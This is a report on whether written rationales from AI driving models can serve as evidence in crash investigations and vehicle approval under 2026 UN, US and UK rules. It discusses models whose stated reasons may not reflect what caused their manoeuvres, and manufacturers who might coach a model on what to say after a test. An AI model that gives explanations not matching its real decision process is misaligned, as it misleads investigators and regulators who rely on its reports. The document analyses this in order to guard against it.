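The UN's new rules on automated driving, described below, include a crash recorder called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* says the recorder can show whether the automated system was in control, and therefore who is liable. It also stores detailed data around the event, so investigators can work out what happened and how the system responded. Investigators don't need the system's own account of its reasons for either purpose.

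In April 2026 the working group on recorders agreed to make images mandatory, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) gives the interval as seven seconds either side of the triggering event. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 94 metres in seven seconds, so the images should usually show when the pedestrian came into view. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) also lists changes to the provisions on "detected objects" that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had proposed in February. To find out whether the car had registered somebody, a record of detected objects would be more useful than a rationale.

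With enough data, investigators could also repeat the grounding and coupling tests on the crash itself. They would need every camera view the model used, the record of the car's movement, the exact version of the model and the random seed. A few images from the recorder might not be enough. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raises concerns about the difficulty of reproducing behaviour and finding root causes in end-to-end systems, where a single AI model does the whole driving task.

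If the model wrote a rationale before the crash, investigators should keep it with its timestamp, because it is at least a record of what the model produced at that moment. If somebody asks the model afterwards why it didn't stop, its answer is new text about a recording. That answer has the weaknesses of a human driver's delayed commentary, and the model also has no memory of the event to draw on.

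### Evidence for approval

Approval depends on how a system behaves across all the conditions it will meet, so an authority should worry most about errors that distort the evidence as a whole. For example, a manufacturer might choose flattering examples, test the commentary on scenes from the training data, or, after the test, train the model on what to say.

The usefulness of a commentary as evidence depends on the claim being tested. If a manufacturer claims that its car gives way to pedestrians at crossings, the paths the car took in tests are direct evidence, and the commentary adds very little. If the claim is that remote operators receive an accurate description of hazards, the commentary itself must be tested. The manufacturer would need to report how often the model mentions hazards that are present and how often it mentions hazards that aren't.

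How often the commentary disagrees with the car's path might also serve as a warning sign once the cars are on the road, but someone would have to show that it predicts danger. The European Commission has done this for simpler measures, using recordings that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That distance can be measured without a language model, so a commentary-based indicator would have to add information that the distance doesn't provide.

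### What regulators require in 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved two texts that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and those in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it.

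Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to do so.

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the authority reviews. It must also have a safety management system and monitor its vehicles in use. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

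None of the published summaries of these rules lists a model's stated reasons as a form of evidence. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the US road safety regulator sought views on the draft, names driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring. But a safety case is open-ended by design, so a manufacturer could probably include rationales in one, and would then have to argue for what they prove. An assessor could fairly ask for the results of an editing test before accepting a rationale as the reason for a manoeuvre.

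Regulators may soon face this question. In its paper on end-to-end systems, Japan also complains that it is hard to see how they make decisions, and suggests considering specific requirements for them. The subject is on the agenda of a UN working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers could offer written reasoning as a way to see how the systems decide. Regulators would be unwise to accept it without causal tests, because the paths of current models depend only weakly on their words.

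Model updates are another open issue. In October the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers manage AI through an organisational system covering data, development, validation and changes. GlobalAutoRegs lists as one advantage that model updates would not need to be approved again. That could work for commentary if the manufacturer's process included a fresh test after each retraining. Otherwise an authority could be relying on mention rates that no longer hold for the updated model.

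The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and on 31 July it opened a consultation that is due to run for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, human-machine interfaces and data recording among the guidance's possible chapters. Companies must already report certain crashes. NHTSA (2026) proposed in March to continue those requirements in a streamlined form. The agency received fourteen comments and has since asked the White House budget office to approve the requirements for another three years.

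In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety standard. It makes a company, the Authorised Self-Driving Entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and TRL notes that this company would be legally liable if the system was in control at the time of an incident. The Act also makes it an offence for the company to give false or misleading information relevant to safety. Before telling the authorities that its car slowed "because of the pedestrian", a company would be wise to rerun the driving system on the recording with the pedestrian edited out and check that the car no longer slows.
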